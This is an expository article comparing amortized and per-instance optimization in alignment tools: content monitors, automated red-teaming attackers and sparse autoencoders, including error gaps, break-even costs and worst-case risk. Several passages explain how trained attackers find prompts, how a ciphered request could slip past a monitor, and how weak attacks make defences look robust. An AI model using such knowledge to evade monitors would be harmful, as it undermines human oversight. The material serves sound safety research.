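# Amortized and per-instance optimization in AI alignment tools, and where each fails

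## What it means to amortize an optimization

Amortized optimization trains a model on many versions of a problem so that the model can predict the solution to a new version in a single pass, rather than solving it from scratch. To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Training takes a lot of computation, but that work is spread over all the later answers, each of which takes very little more. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the word to research on variational inference, where statisticians fit simple probability distributions to complicated ones. In one example from that field, a trained model took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems that an ordinary solver needed 8 seconds to solve equally well.

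The same choice arises for several tools in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. A monitor, for example, reads the exchanges between an AI model and its users and flags those that break a policy, such as a rule against helping with fraud. A busy service may produce millions of exchanges a day, and the monitor checks each one against the same policy.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) cut down a language model and trained it on about 167,000 records, some labeled by a jury of language models and the rest scored by a larger teacher model. The trained model reads a conversation once and returns 14 numbers, one for each category of harm. It writes no text and doesn't need a copy of the policy, because the policy was built in during training. Alternatively, a general-purpose language model can be given the policy with each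 conversation and reason in writing before it gives a verdict. The general-purpose models in the comparison used about 5 to 14 times as much computation per item. However, their operators can change the policy by editing a page of text, whereas Iris Content Guard has to be retrained.

An *amortized method*, such as Iris Content Guard, is a model trained once on many cases that then predicts the answer to a new case in one pass. A *per-instance method* searches, optimizes or reasons afresh when each case arrives.

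### The general form

A little notation shows that the two methods are after the same thing. Call the case at hand the context, $c$, and call a candidate answer $z$. An objective $J(z; c)$ measures how bad the answer $z$ is for the context $c$, so lower is better. A per-instance solver takes one context and looks for

$$z^*(c) \in \arg\min_z J(z; c),$$

then starts over with the next. An amortized method has a model $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which maps a context straight to an answer. Training looks for the parameters that do best on average over a distribution $p(c)$ of contexts:

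$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\, J(f_\theta(c); c) \,\big].$$

Apart from notation, this is the formulation in Amos. The solver adjusts the answer for one context, while training adjusts parameters shared by all contexts, so improving the answer for one can make another worse. Contexts that are very rare under $p(c)$ have almost no effect on training.

Another way to train $f_\theta$ is by regression, which means collecting good answers for a sample of contexts, from a slow solver or human labellers, and training the model to reproduce them. Regression doesn't require computing $J$, but producing the answers takes compute or human labour, and the method can fail where a context has several equally good answers. It also penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether they ruin the answer or barely change $J$.

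Attackers, monitors and one of the main interpretability tools all fit this form.

| Tool | Context $c$ | Answer $z$ | What $J$ measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | a harmful goal, sometimes with a target model | a prompt | how often the prompt fails to produce the harmful behaviour |
| Monitor | a conversation, sometimes with a policy | a verdict or score | disagreement with the correct verdict under the policy |
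| Sparse code | an activation inside a network | the few concepts active in it | error in rebuilding the activation, plus a charge for using concepts |

The attacker comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version in which a language model writes and carries out the attacks. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test goals for which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour.

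*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) amortizes the attack. It trains Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to write a prompt for a goal given in plain words, using reinforcement learning to reward well-formed prompts that succeed against a target. PAIR, an older attack, works per instance. An attacker model drafts a prompt for one test case and revises it repeatedly, without further training. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction among automated prompt injection attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will process.

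The main design choice for a monitor is what its context includes. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier that also answers in a single pass, but its context pairs the content with a question describing the safety concern. An operator can change the question without retraining, but training has to cover more, since it must include the likely questions as well as the likely conversations.

The notation does not show whether anyone can compute $J$ when the case arrives, and this varies by application. An attacker can estimate it by trying the prompt on the target. For a sparse code, $J$ is simple arithmetic. A monitor's operator cannot compute it, because that would require already knowing the correct verdict. A language model that reasons about one conversation is therefore a solver only in a loose sense. It uses more computation on the case, which the operator hopes will bring the verdict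 closer to the right one. Training has a milder form of this problem because its labels are somewhat unreliable. The jury behind Iris Content Guard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

### Activations, dictionaries and sparse codes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. The simplest way to extract information from activations is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on them. Ovalle and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of their original language model to see where policy violations were easiest to detect. The probes did better at layer 18 than at layer 32, the last, so the team discarded the 14 layers after layer 18. A probe is the simplest kind of amortized method, and it can detect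 only what its training data was labeled for.

Sparse coding is more ambitious. It assumes that an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, with each direction standing for some concept. The stock is the *dictionary*, a matrix $D$ with one column per concept and many more columns than the activation has numbers. Given an activation $x$, the task is to find the code $z$, which lists how much of each concept is present, by minimizing

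$$J(z; x) = \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing $x$ from the dictionary. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, weighted by $\lambda$.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal, roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ can be written as one unit of the horizontal direction plus one unit of the vertical, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as 1.41 units of the diagonal alone, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both codes rebuild the activation, so the lower penalty favours the second, which uses a single concept.

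With thousands of directions, there is generally no formula for the best code, so solvers approach it iteratively. The traditional solver, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm), starts from some code and adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error. It then shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any entry smaller than that amount to exactly zero, and repeats both steps.

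This means a separate optimization for every activation, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, note, and even a short document yields thousands of activations. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, replaces the repetition with a trained encoder:

$$f_\theta(x) = \sigma(Wx + b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix, $b$ a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ a simple function that sets most entries to zero. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two popular choices for $\sigma$: ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies the code by the dictionary to rebuild $x$. In the standard set-up, training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to lower the same $J$, averaged over the training activations. *Compute Optimal Inference and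 Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes this set-up alongside sparse coding. The encoder's code may be worse than the one a solver would find, and this shortfall is called the amortization gap.

The time saved by amortizing varies widely. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that normally picks dictionary entries one at a time. The encoder was about 11,000 times as fast as the solver for an ordinary dense SAE, but only 2.6 times as fast in a sparsely connected design, where the solver could pick all its entries at once.

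### When training pays for itself

Let training cost $T$, let each amortized answer cost $a$, and let each per-instance answer cost $s$. After $n$ cases the amortized method has cost $T + na$ and the per-instance method $ns$. The two totals are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{T}{s - a},$$

which is the training cost divided by the saving per case. Beyond $n^*$ the amortized method is cheaper. If $s$ is no larger than $a$, it never is.

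Training a monitor saves money only if it handles enough cases before it has to be retrained. Suppose a monitor costs \$20,000 to train, including labels, and \$0.0001 per conversation to run, while a reasoning model costs \$0.0021 per conversation. The monitor saves \$0.002 per conversation, so it recovers its training cost after ten million conversations. A service with a million conversations a day reaches that point in ten days. If the service revises its policy every week and has to retrain from scratch each time, the monitor handles only seven million conversations between retrainings, and the reasoning model is cheaper. The reasoning model is also cheaper for a research team with 50,000 logs to audit, because it costs \$105 in total, compared with \$20,000 just to train the monitor.

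*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) reports timings that can be used to calculate a break-even point. The statistical task was to infer the parameters behind a set of observations, and the per-instance solver was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores plausible parameter values step by step. One application used data from 15,000 people who took a test of quick decisions. The paper estimates that running the solver on everyone would take 11,594 minutes, or about 46 seconds per person. Training the amortized model took 85 minutes, and its answers then took well under a second each, so the break-even point is roughly 110 people. For a simpler model in the same paper, it is about a dozen datasets.

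The formula counts only computing costs and treats answers from the two methods as equally good. If the cheaper answers are worse, $a$ should also include the harm from the additional errors. For a monitor that misses a serious violation, that harm might be much larger than the computing cost.

### Between the two ends

So far the choice has looked like either-or, but it is a matter of degree. The most common mixture uses the trained model for a first guess and then improves the guess on the case itself. With an objective that has gradients, this means starting from $z^0 = f_\theta(c)$ and taking a few steps

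$$z^{k+1} = z^k - \alpha \nabla_z J(z^k; c),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Amos distinguishes two ways to set this up. In warm-starting, one trains the model to make good first guesses and adds the steps afterwards. A *semi-amortized* model includes the steps in training, so that the parameters get credit for the answer after refinement. A guess that is poor in itself but easy to improve then counts as a good one. Amos cites results from variational inference in which training through the steps helped.

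Sparse coding can also combine amortized and per-instance optimization. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a trained encoder, modelled on a few rounds of ISTA, to produce initial codes, then refines them with iterative steps that use the full objective. One can also keep an SAE's dictionary, discard its encoder and solve for each code separately, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimization. This method is still partly amortized, because the dictionary was learned from a great many activations.

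The workflow in Li and colleagues adds a way to select which cases get extra computation. It first tests whether a dataset resembles the training data. If so, it keeps the trained model's answer. If not, it reweights that answer, and if a further check fails, it runs MCMC starting from the trained model's output. Of the 15,000 people in the decision study, 13,498 needed only the trained model and 827 needed the reweighting, while MCMC gave an acceptable answer for 554 of the remaining 675. The whole job took 659 minutes, so including the hard cases barely changes the break-even point. Using the trained model's rejected answers as starting points shortened the MCMC runs in two of the four applications, though in one of the others random starting points did better early on.

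Attackers and monitors also mix the two approaches. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that is a trained model with a tool for testing prompts on the target. Within one attempt, it can explore variants of a message, or write code to generate them, before submitting a final attack. It therefore combines large-scale amortization with per-instance search. According to *Agent Against Agent*, the training takes about as much computation as a full round of reinforcement learning for a frontier model.

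*AdaGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks a conversation against a list of policies, can give its verdicts immediately, write out its reasoning for every policy, or reason only about the policies it predicts will be difficult. Some deployed monitors instead use two models, one that screens everything with little compute and another that uses more compute to examine whatever the first flags.

The reasoning monitor is only partly per-instance. It is a language model that spends effort on each conversation, but it learned to reason by training on a vast number of other texts and problems, so each step of its reasoning is an amortized prediction. It chains those predictions together anew for each conversation. Unlike an attacker or a sparse-coding solver, the monitor also can't improve its verdict by checking $J$, so a longer chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

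### Training for a single case

Amortized methods always involve a trained model, but a method can train a model without amortizing anything. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, for example, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) continued training an open language model by reinforcement learning on a single problem, such as making a particular piece of GPU code run faster. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempted solutions per step, and cost around \$500. They kept the best solution found. They state that the model need not do well on average or on any other problem, and their training objective favours the rare excellent attempt over a good typical one.

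This is per-instance optimization, even though it changes the weights of a neural network. Nothing carries over to the next problem, which costs another \$500. Amos observes that training by gradient descent is the same as solving the problem by gradient descent when the distribution $p(c)$ contains a single context and the "model" outputs its own parameters.

If a red team trains an attacker against one target model for one harmful goal and then discards it, the team has run a per-instance attack, however much reinforcement learning it used. If it trains the attacker on many goals against the same target, it has amortized over goals but not over targets. *Agent Against Agent* notes that attack patterns learned this way may carry over to other cases with the same target but have limited success on new targets, and that GPT-Red's developers trained against a diverse set of targets for this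 reason. So whether a method is amortized depends on what one counts as a case.

### Direct and amortized optimizers

The researcher Beren Millidge applies the same distinction to AI systems rather than to the tools for examining them. He contrasts *direct* optimization, which works out the best response to each new situation, with *amortized* optimization, which learns a mapping from situations to responses and then applies it. A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves is a direct optimizer, while a network trained on millions of games that picks a move without searching is an amortized one. A reader of his essay gave an example from language models. Given a reward model that scores outputs, one can optimize directly by generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one, or amortize by using the scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs on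 the first attempt.

Millidge thinks amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. Given enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, because a deeper search may find a very different kind of plan. Its safety then depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right. An amortized system's behaviour depends on its training data and on how well the network generalizes from it. He argues that with unlimited computation, it would converge on an accurate model of the solutions in its data, not on the best possible solution. He concludes that amortized systems are less likely to make sudden leaps in capability, and that choosing their training data is as much a part of aligning them as choosing the reward.

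Readers objected that the line between amortized and direct optimization is too blurry to support this. One pointed out that practically any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't make it benign. Others doubted that direct optimization needs an explicit search procedure. A large network might do something like a search within a single pass, and a language model that feeds its output back in as input can plan over many passes. Readers also challenged the argument from unlimited computation, arguing that developers could use the computation to generate more training data, which would then contain the solutions that make a direct optimizer dangerous. Millidge partly agrees. He expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization and allows that training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer inside it, though he thinks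 current architectures make a powerful one hard to build.

The objections seem to show that a system isn't necessarily safe because it is amortized, but they leave Millidge's original distinction intact. An amortized system's mistakes depend heavily on its training data, while a direct optimizer's depend more on its objective and how far it searches. This difference also applies to attackers, monitors and sparse codes, where people can choose the method and, in some cases, measure the mistakes.

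## Theory: sources of error in amortized and per-instance methods

A trained model may give a poor answer because it can't express a good one, or because it can but picks a worse one. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the two effects separately. In a variational autoencoder, a decoder network generates data, such as images, from a short list of hidden numbers, and an encoder network estimates which hidden numbers could have produced a given image. The exact answer is a complicated probability distribution, so the encoder usually gives a simpler one, with an independent bell curve for each hidden number.

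As before, let $z^*(c)$ be the best answer of the permitted form for case $c$. Let $J_{\min}(c)$ be the lowest value that an answer of any form could reach. Adding and subtracting $J(z^*(c); c)$ splits the error of the amortized answer in two:

$$J(f_\theta(c); c) - J_{\min}(c) = \underbrace{J(z^*(c); c) - J_{\min}(c)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{J(f_\theta(c); c) - J(z^*(c); c)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

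Neither part of the error can be negative. The approximation gap comes from the form of the answer, so a per-instance solver that uses the same form has the same gap. Iris Content Guard returns scores for 14 categories of harm, and training can't make it report a fifteenth. Likewise, a search over single messages can't find an attack that requires several messages.

The amortization gap comes from using one model for every case. For sparse codes, Mencattini and colleagues write it as $J$ for the encoder's code minus the lowest $J$ possible with the same dictionary. In the earlier example of the activation $(1, 1)$, an encoder that returned one unit each of horizontal and vertical, instead of the diagonal alone, would have an amortization gap of about $0.59\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small.

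To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues fitted the bell curves to each image separately, without the encoder, until the fit stopped improving. The results below are in nats, a unit of log-probability.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

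The encoder had trained on these images, so its errors can't be due to unfamiliar cases. If the separate fits stopped short of the best answer, the true amortization gaps are even larger. The approximation gaps are small partly because the decoder learned to make the exact estimates resemble bell curves. Similarly, because an SAE trains its dictionary alongside its encoder, the dictionary might come to suit the encoder rather than the network's concepts, which would make the measured amortization gap misleadingly small.

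Making the encoder more powerful by widening its layers from 200 units to 500 lowered the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. An encoder with no hidden layers, trained for a fixed MNIST decoder, had a gap of 43 nats. Letting it output a more flexible distribution cut this to about 13, because the extra parameters also made the encoder more powerful. The approximation and amortization gaps are therefore not independent in practice.

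*Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) gives an exact condition for when a shared function can match separate optimization, and shows that in some statistical models no function can, however expressive it is. Giving the function more data as input sometimes solves this. For models where it doesn't, the paper suggests semi-amortized methods.

### New cases and larger encoders

Monitors and SAEs mostly meet cases that were not in their training data. Write $A_{\text{train}}$ for the average amortization gap on the training cases and $A_{\text{new}}$ for the average on new ones. Then

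$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{train}} + (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{train}}),$$

and the term in brackets is the generalization error. If the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, a held-out sample gives a fair estimate of it. Under distribution shift they come from somewhere else, and the held-out sample may say little about them.

Making the encoder more powerful can lower $A_{\text{train}}$ but raise the generalization error by more. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) compared a large encoder with a smaller one on MNIST test images. The approximation and amortization gaps together came to 11.32 nats with the large encoder and 8.54 with the smaller one. The decoder trained with the large encoder was also about half a nat worse on the test images. Cremer and colleagues had also found that a larger encoder overfitted, learning peculiarities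 of the training images, but in their experiments the decoder did not get worse.

Shu and colleagues then restricted the encoder by adding random noise to its inputs during training, which reduced the combined gap on MNIST to between 6.3 and 6.8 nats. The noise also helped on a set of silhouettes but slightly increased the gap on OMNIGLOT, a collection of characters from many alphabets. All three datasets are small, which makes overfitting more likely, so a model trained on far more data might benefit less.

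The analysis of the noise suggests what an amortized model does with an unfamiliar input. Under simplifying assumptions, the ideal encoder trained with noise returns an average of the best answers for the training cases, weighted toward the cases closest to the input. Too little noise leads to memorization, and too much gives every input the same answer. An input far from all the training data still gets an answer based on the nearest training cases, and that answer may show no sign of being unreliable.

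*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) checks whether the encoder or the decoder is overfitting by comparing the ordinary encoder with one trained on the test images. With the second encoder, test performance stayed nearly stable as training went on, which suggests that the overfitting came mostly from the ordinary encoder rather than the decoder. This comparison can identify the source of the error but not fix it, because an encoder in use can't train on its future inputs. A per-instance solver can work on each new input when it arrives, so it avoids this error except in parts trained beforehand, such as a dictionary.

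### Averages and worst cases

Training and testing usually rely on averages, which can hide a total failure on rare inputs. Suppose a monitor misjudges every conversation of one kind, such as requests written in a particular cipher, and one in 10,000 ordinary conversations is of that kind. This failure lowers the monitor's average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A change that caused the failure but raised accuracy on all other conversations by 0.02 points would therefore count as an improvement in training.

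A random test set of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no case from the region. If it contains one or two, the errors look like noise. But an attacker who discovers the cipher can use it in every request, and the monitor's accuracy on those requests is zero.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difference formally. If $\ell(c)$ is the loss on case $c$, the expected risk and the worst-case risk are

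$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}[\ell(c)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{c\,:\,p(c) > 0} \ell(c).$$

A model with low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. Researchers can estimate expected risk from a sample, but finding the worst case would generally require an exhaustive search of the possible inputs.

Larger random samples don't help much when failures are very rare. If a behaviour has a probability well below $1/n$, a sample of size $n$ will almost always contain no example of it, and probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ then look the same (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Their paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tests alternatives to random sampling on small language models, estimating how often random text makes a model output a particular unlikely token. They used about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text to establish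 the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had only 65,536 runs.

The best estimates generally came from searching for inputs that produced the token, then correcting for the search's bias towards them. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs did less well, though still better than plain sampling. A search-based estimate is likely to fail if triggering inputs are hard to find, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, which doesn't require finding such inputs.

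Testers can also amortize the search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a model that learns from the failures of weaker agents to predict where a stronger agent will fail, so that testers can concentrate on those situations. In many settings, a practical number of random tests will probably find no failures, so even an imperfect predictor is, according to the paper, a large improvement. But if the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, the tests will seldom include that situation and will often understate the risk. The paper suggests running random tests in parallel, which at worst makes the evaluation take twice as long as random testing alone.

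### Why an SAE's encoder falls short

Part of an SAE's amortization gap comes from the encoder's design, and more training can't remove it. O'Neill and colleagues show this using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from relatively few measurements. Suppose a network has $N$ concepts, up to $K$ of which can be active at once (with $K \geq 2$), and stores them in an activation of only $M$ numbers. If $M$ is at least about $K \log(N/K)$, and the dictionary keeps different sparse codes clearly apart, a solver can recover the correct code. They prove that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a simple nonlinear function can't do so for every code, so its amortization gap is not zero.

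O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts, two dimensions and at most two active concepts. If amounts could be negative, two dimensions would be too few for any method, so assume they are zero or positive, and let the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each concept leaves the activation unchanged. No other change to the code has this property. A solver can therefore take any code that fits the activation and shift all three amounts equally until the smallest is zero. The result is the only valid code with at most two active concepts, so exact recovery is possible.

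The SAE's encoder applies a linear map to the activation, which gives one number per concept, and then applies ReLU to each number. Let $p_{ij}$ be the number the map gives for concept $i$ when one unit of concept $j$ is present alone. The proof that the encoder must fail has four steps.

1. One unit of concept 1 alone must produce an output of 1 for concept 1, so $p_{11} = 1$. By the same reasoning, $p_{22} = p_{33} = 1$.
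2. One unit each of concepts 1 and 2 must also produce an output of 1 for concept 1. The map is linear, so $p_{11} + p_{12} = 1$, and therefore $p_{12} = 0$.
3. The same holds for every other pair, so the nine numbers form the identity matrix, which has rank 3.
4. The map receives only two numbers, so the matrix can have rank 2 at most. This is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

An encoder therefore has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Suppose it measures how far the activation extends along each direction. For one unit of concept 1, it computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the negative numbers, leaving the correct code. For one unit each of concepts 1 and 2, it computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code contains half the correct amount of each. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes errors of this kind in its own theoretical model, where features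 shrink or vanish when the codes are not sparse enough for the encoder to separate them.

Adding a constant offset for each concept doesn't help, because the output has to be right at every strength. TopK doesn't help either, since it leaves the numbers it keeps unchanged. The argument need not apply to an encoder with more layers, or to one that refines its code over several rounds, but training one well may be hard. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun in which learning a good encoder required a specialized recurrent network, even though the dictionary was fixed and a solver supplied the correct codes.

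O'Neill and colleagues argue that their theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes, because those results are local and probabilistic. The earlier proofs assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary and that the codes follow some random distribution, and they guarantee recovery only with high probability. Many also require only approximate recovery. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code in one pass. An encoder can satisfy the earlier results by handling almost all typical codes and still fail on others.

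This answers the objection but limits what the theorem implies in practice. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is. In the 120-degree example, the encoder still identified the right two concepts, which might be all a researcher needs. How much the failures matter depends on which codes the network produces and whether an adversary can steer it towards those the encoder handles badly.

### Counting dimensions

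Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that linear recovery needs more dimensions than nonlinear recovery, by a factor that grows with the number of active concepts. Suppose there are $m$ concepts, at most $k$ of which are active at once. A nonlinear method can recover the code from an activation with on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough.

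With a million concepts and 100 active, and with constant factors left out, this gives

$$\text{nonlinear: } 100 \times \ln(10{,}000) \approx 920, \qquad \text{linear: } \frac{100^2}{\ln(100)} \times \ln(10{,}000) \approx 20{,}000.$$

Because the constants are missing, these numbers show how the requirements scale, not how wide a real network has to be. The proof of the linear bound also needs $m$ to be larger than about $5k^3$ to keep the permitted error smaller than a fully active concept, and this example doesn't meet that condition. With 20 active concepts the condition holds, and the same formulas give about 220 and 1,400.

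The $k^2$ comes from interference. A linear readout for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. If 100 active concepts each contribute 0.01, they can add up to 1, which looks like a fully active concept. Keeping each overlap below $\epsilon/k$ keeps the total error below $\epsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow roughly with $k^2$. A nonlinear solver avoids this by searching for a set of concepts that jointly explains the whole activation.

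Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and a function such as ReLU does not change how the required number of dimensions grows, so the bound covers the usual SAE encoder. But the bound, like O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, concerns the worst case. If the 100 small contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.1 rather than 1. A linear readout can therefore work well on most activations with far fewer dimensions than the bound requires.

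Researchers disagree about whether a stronger encoder is desirable. A powerful encoder might find concepts that play no part in the network's behaviour, because the network's next layer also starts with a linear map and can't directly use a concept that only a nonlinear solver could recover. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for simple encoders to this concern, but they consider the restriction too severe because the activations are themselves the product of many rounds of nonlinear computation. The bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it covers only what one linear step can read, and a network may extract a concept over several layers.

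### Errors of per-instance methods

Solving each case separately removes the amortization gap only if the solver finds the answer that minimizes $J$, and that answer may still be wrong. In the example with the activation $(1, 1)$, the solver picks the diagonal because it gives a lower $J$. If the network had combined the horizontal and vertical concepts, the encoder's answer would be the correct one, despite its amortization gap of $0.59\lambda$.

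Mencattini and colleagues describe two flaws of this kind in the objective that SAEs share with sparse coding. Running a solver for longer corrects neither of them. First, for a given number of active concepts, the dictionary that reconstructs activations best may have entries that mix several concepts. Second, the objective scores each activation on its own. In an image model, where each activation stands for a small patch, shuffling the patches leaves the total score unchanged. A code therefore scores no better for marking one tree consistently across neighbouring patches than for explaining each patch differently.

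Search can also exploit occasional mistakes in the scoring. Suppose an automated judge wrongly counts one in 1,000 failed attacks as a success, and its mistakes are independent. A search that tries 5,000 useless prompts then has a 99% chance of finding at least one that the judge accepts. If real successes are rare, a longer search makes it more likely that the reported attack is one of the judge's mistakes.

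Other errors arise when the search stops before reaching the best solution. Sparse coding with a fixed dictionary and an L1 penalty is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global, and a search can miss it only by running out of time. Attacks on neural networks lack this guarantee, so a search can settle on a prompt that no small change improves, even though a very different prompt would work.

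Uesato and colleagues showed that a defence can seem robust because the attacks used to test it are weak. They re-tested published defences meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Many attacks find such changes by following the model's gradient, so a defence can make them fail by hiding the gradient or making it useless. The re-tests included an attack that instead estimates the gradient from the effects of small random changes. Under stronger attacks, accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for a defence called PixelDefend, from 75% to zero for one that cleaned images before classifying them, and from 36% to below 1% for one that relied on randomness.

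Error from a weak search can only make a model look safer than it is, whereas error from random sampling can go in either direction. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk measured by a particular attack the model's *obscurity* to that attack. Developers who keep improving a defence against one attack may increase the model's obscurity to it without making the model any safer.

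Even a perfect search covers only the cases it is run on. Suppose a red team tries 500 harmful goals, drawn at random from a larger set, and finds no working attack. With 95% confidence, its method would succeed on fewer than about 0.6% of the goals in that set. The result doesn't cover other kinds of goals or stronger attacks. For monitors, cost widens this gap. If a service has a million conversations a day and can afford to have a reasoning model review 1% of them, 990,000 go unreviewed, while an amortized monitor could read them all.

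### What the theory leaves unmeasured

The theory doesn't supply several quantities needed to apply these results to real tools. Researchers can run a solver to estimate an SAE's amortization gap relative to its own dictionary, but this doesn't show whether the dictionary is right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes between recovering a code when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary itself, and notes that an SAE's encoder can exploit shortcuts in its training data. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet the conditions under which the correct code is unique.

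*Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that, under idealized assumptions, a network with enough capacity represents the underlying concepts in a way that sparse coding can recover, while recovery generally fails in a network with too little capacity. One of these assumptions is that all classes in the training data are equally common. The guarantee is for sparse coding, and the one-pass encoder of an SAE may not recover the concepts as well.

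Even less is known about monitors and attackers. An amortization gap measured in nats on pictures of clothing can't be converted into a number of missed violations. Nobody can calculate a monitor's amortization gap on live conversations without the correct verdicts. Nobody knows the best possible attack on a given language model either, so red teams can only establish that its weaknesses are at least as bad as those they have found. The share of real traffic that a monitor judges poorly depends on which weaknesses attackers discover. Sparse codes are easier to study, because researchers can build activations from a dictionary they choose and check how much of it SAEs and solvers recover.

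## Experiments on sparse dictionaries with known features

Researchers test sparse-coding methods on artificial activations whose correct codes are known. They choose a dictionary $D$, draw a code $z$ with a few active concepts, and multiply the two to get an activation $x = Dz$. They give the methods only the activations, then compare the resulting codes with the ones they drew. With a real language model, the correct codes are unknown. Researchers can still check whether a code reconstructs the activation, but a wrong code can also do that well.

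The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Suppose the test set has 1,000 activations. Each true concept then has a list of 1,000 true amounts, and each entry of the learned dictionary has a list of 1,000 estimated amounts. The researcher computes the correlation between every true list and every estimated list, pairs them off one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and averages over the $m$ pairs:

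$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\, \text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)}) \,\big|,$$

where $\pi$ is the pairing. A score of 1 means that the method recovered every concept, apart from order, sign and scale. Lower scores are harder to read. An MCC of 0.3 could mean that a method recovered 30% of the concepts perfectly and missed the rest, or that it tracked all of them weakly. It also doesn't show whether the dictionary or the code is at fault, so researchers often compare the learned directions with the true ones as well.

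### How FISTA finds a code

FISTA is a faster version of ISTA, the traditional sparse-coding solver. It starts with a code of zeros and repeats four steps.

1. Move the current code $z^{(t)}$ a little further in the direction of its last change, which gives a trial code $q^{(t)}$.
2. Rebuild the activation from the trial code and compute the error.
3. Adjust every entry of the trial code according to how well its dictionary direction matches the error.
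4. Shrink every entry towards zero, as ISTA does.

In symbols, with step size $\eta$ and a momentum weight $\beta_t$,

$$q^{(t)} = z^{(t)} + \beta_t \big(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad z^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda}\Big(q^{(t)} - 2\eta D^\top \big(D q^{(t)} - x\big)\Big),$$

where $S_{\eta\lambda}$ is the shrinking step. ISTA is the same procedure without step 1.

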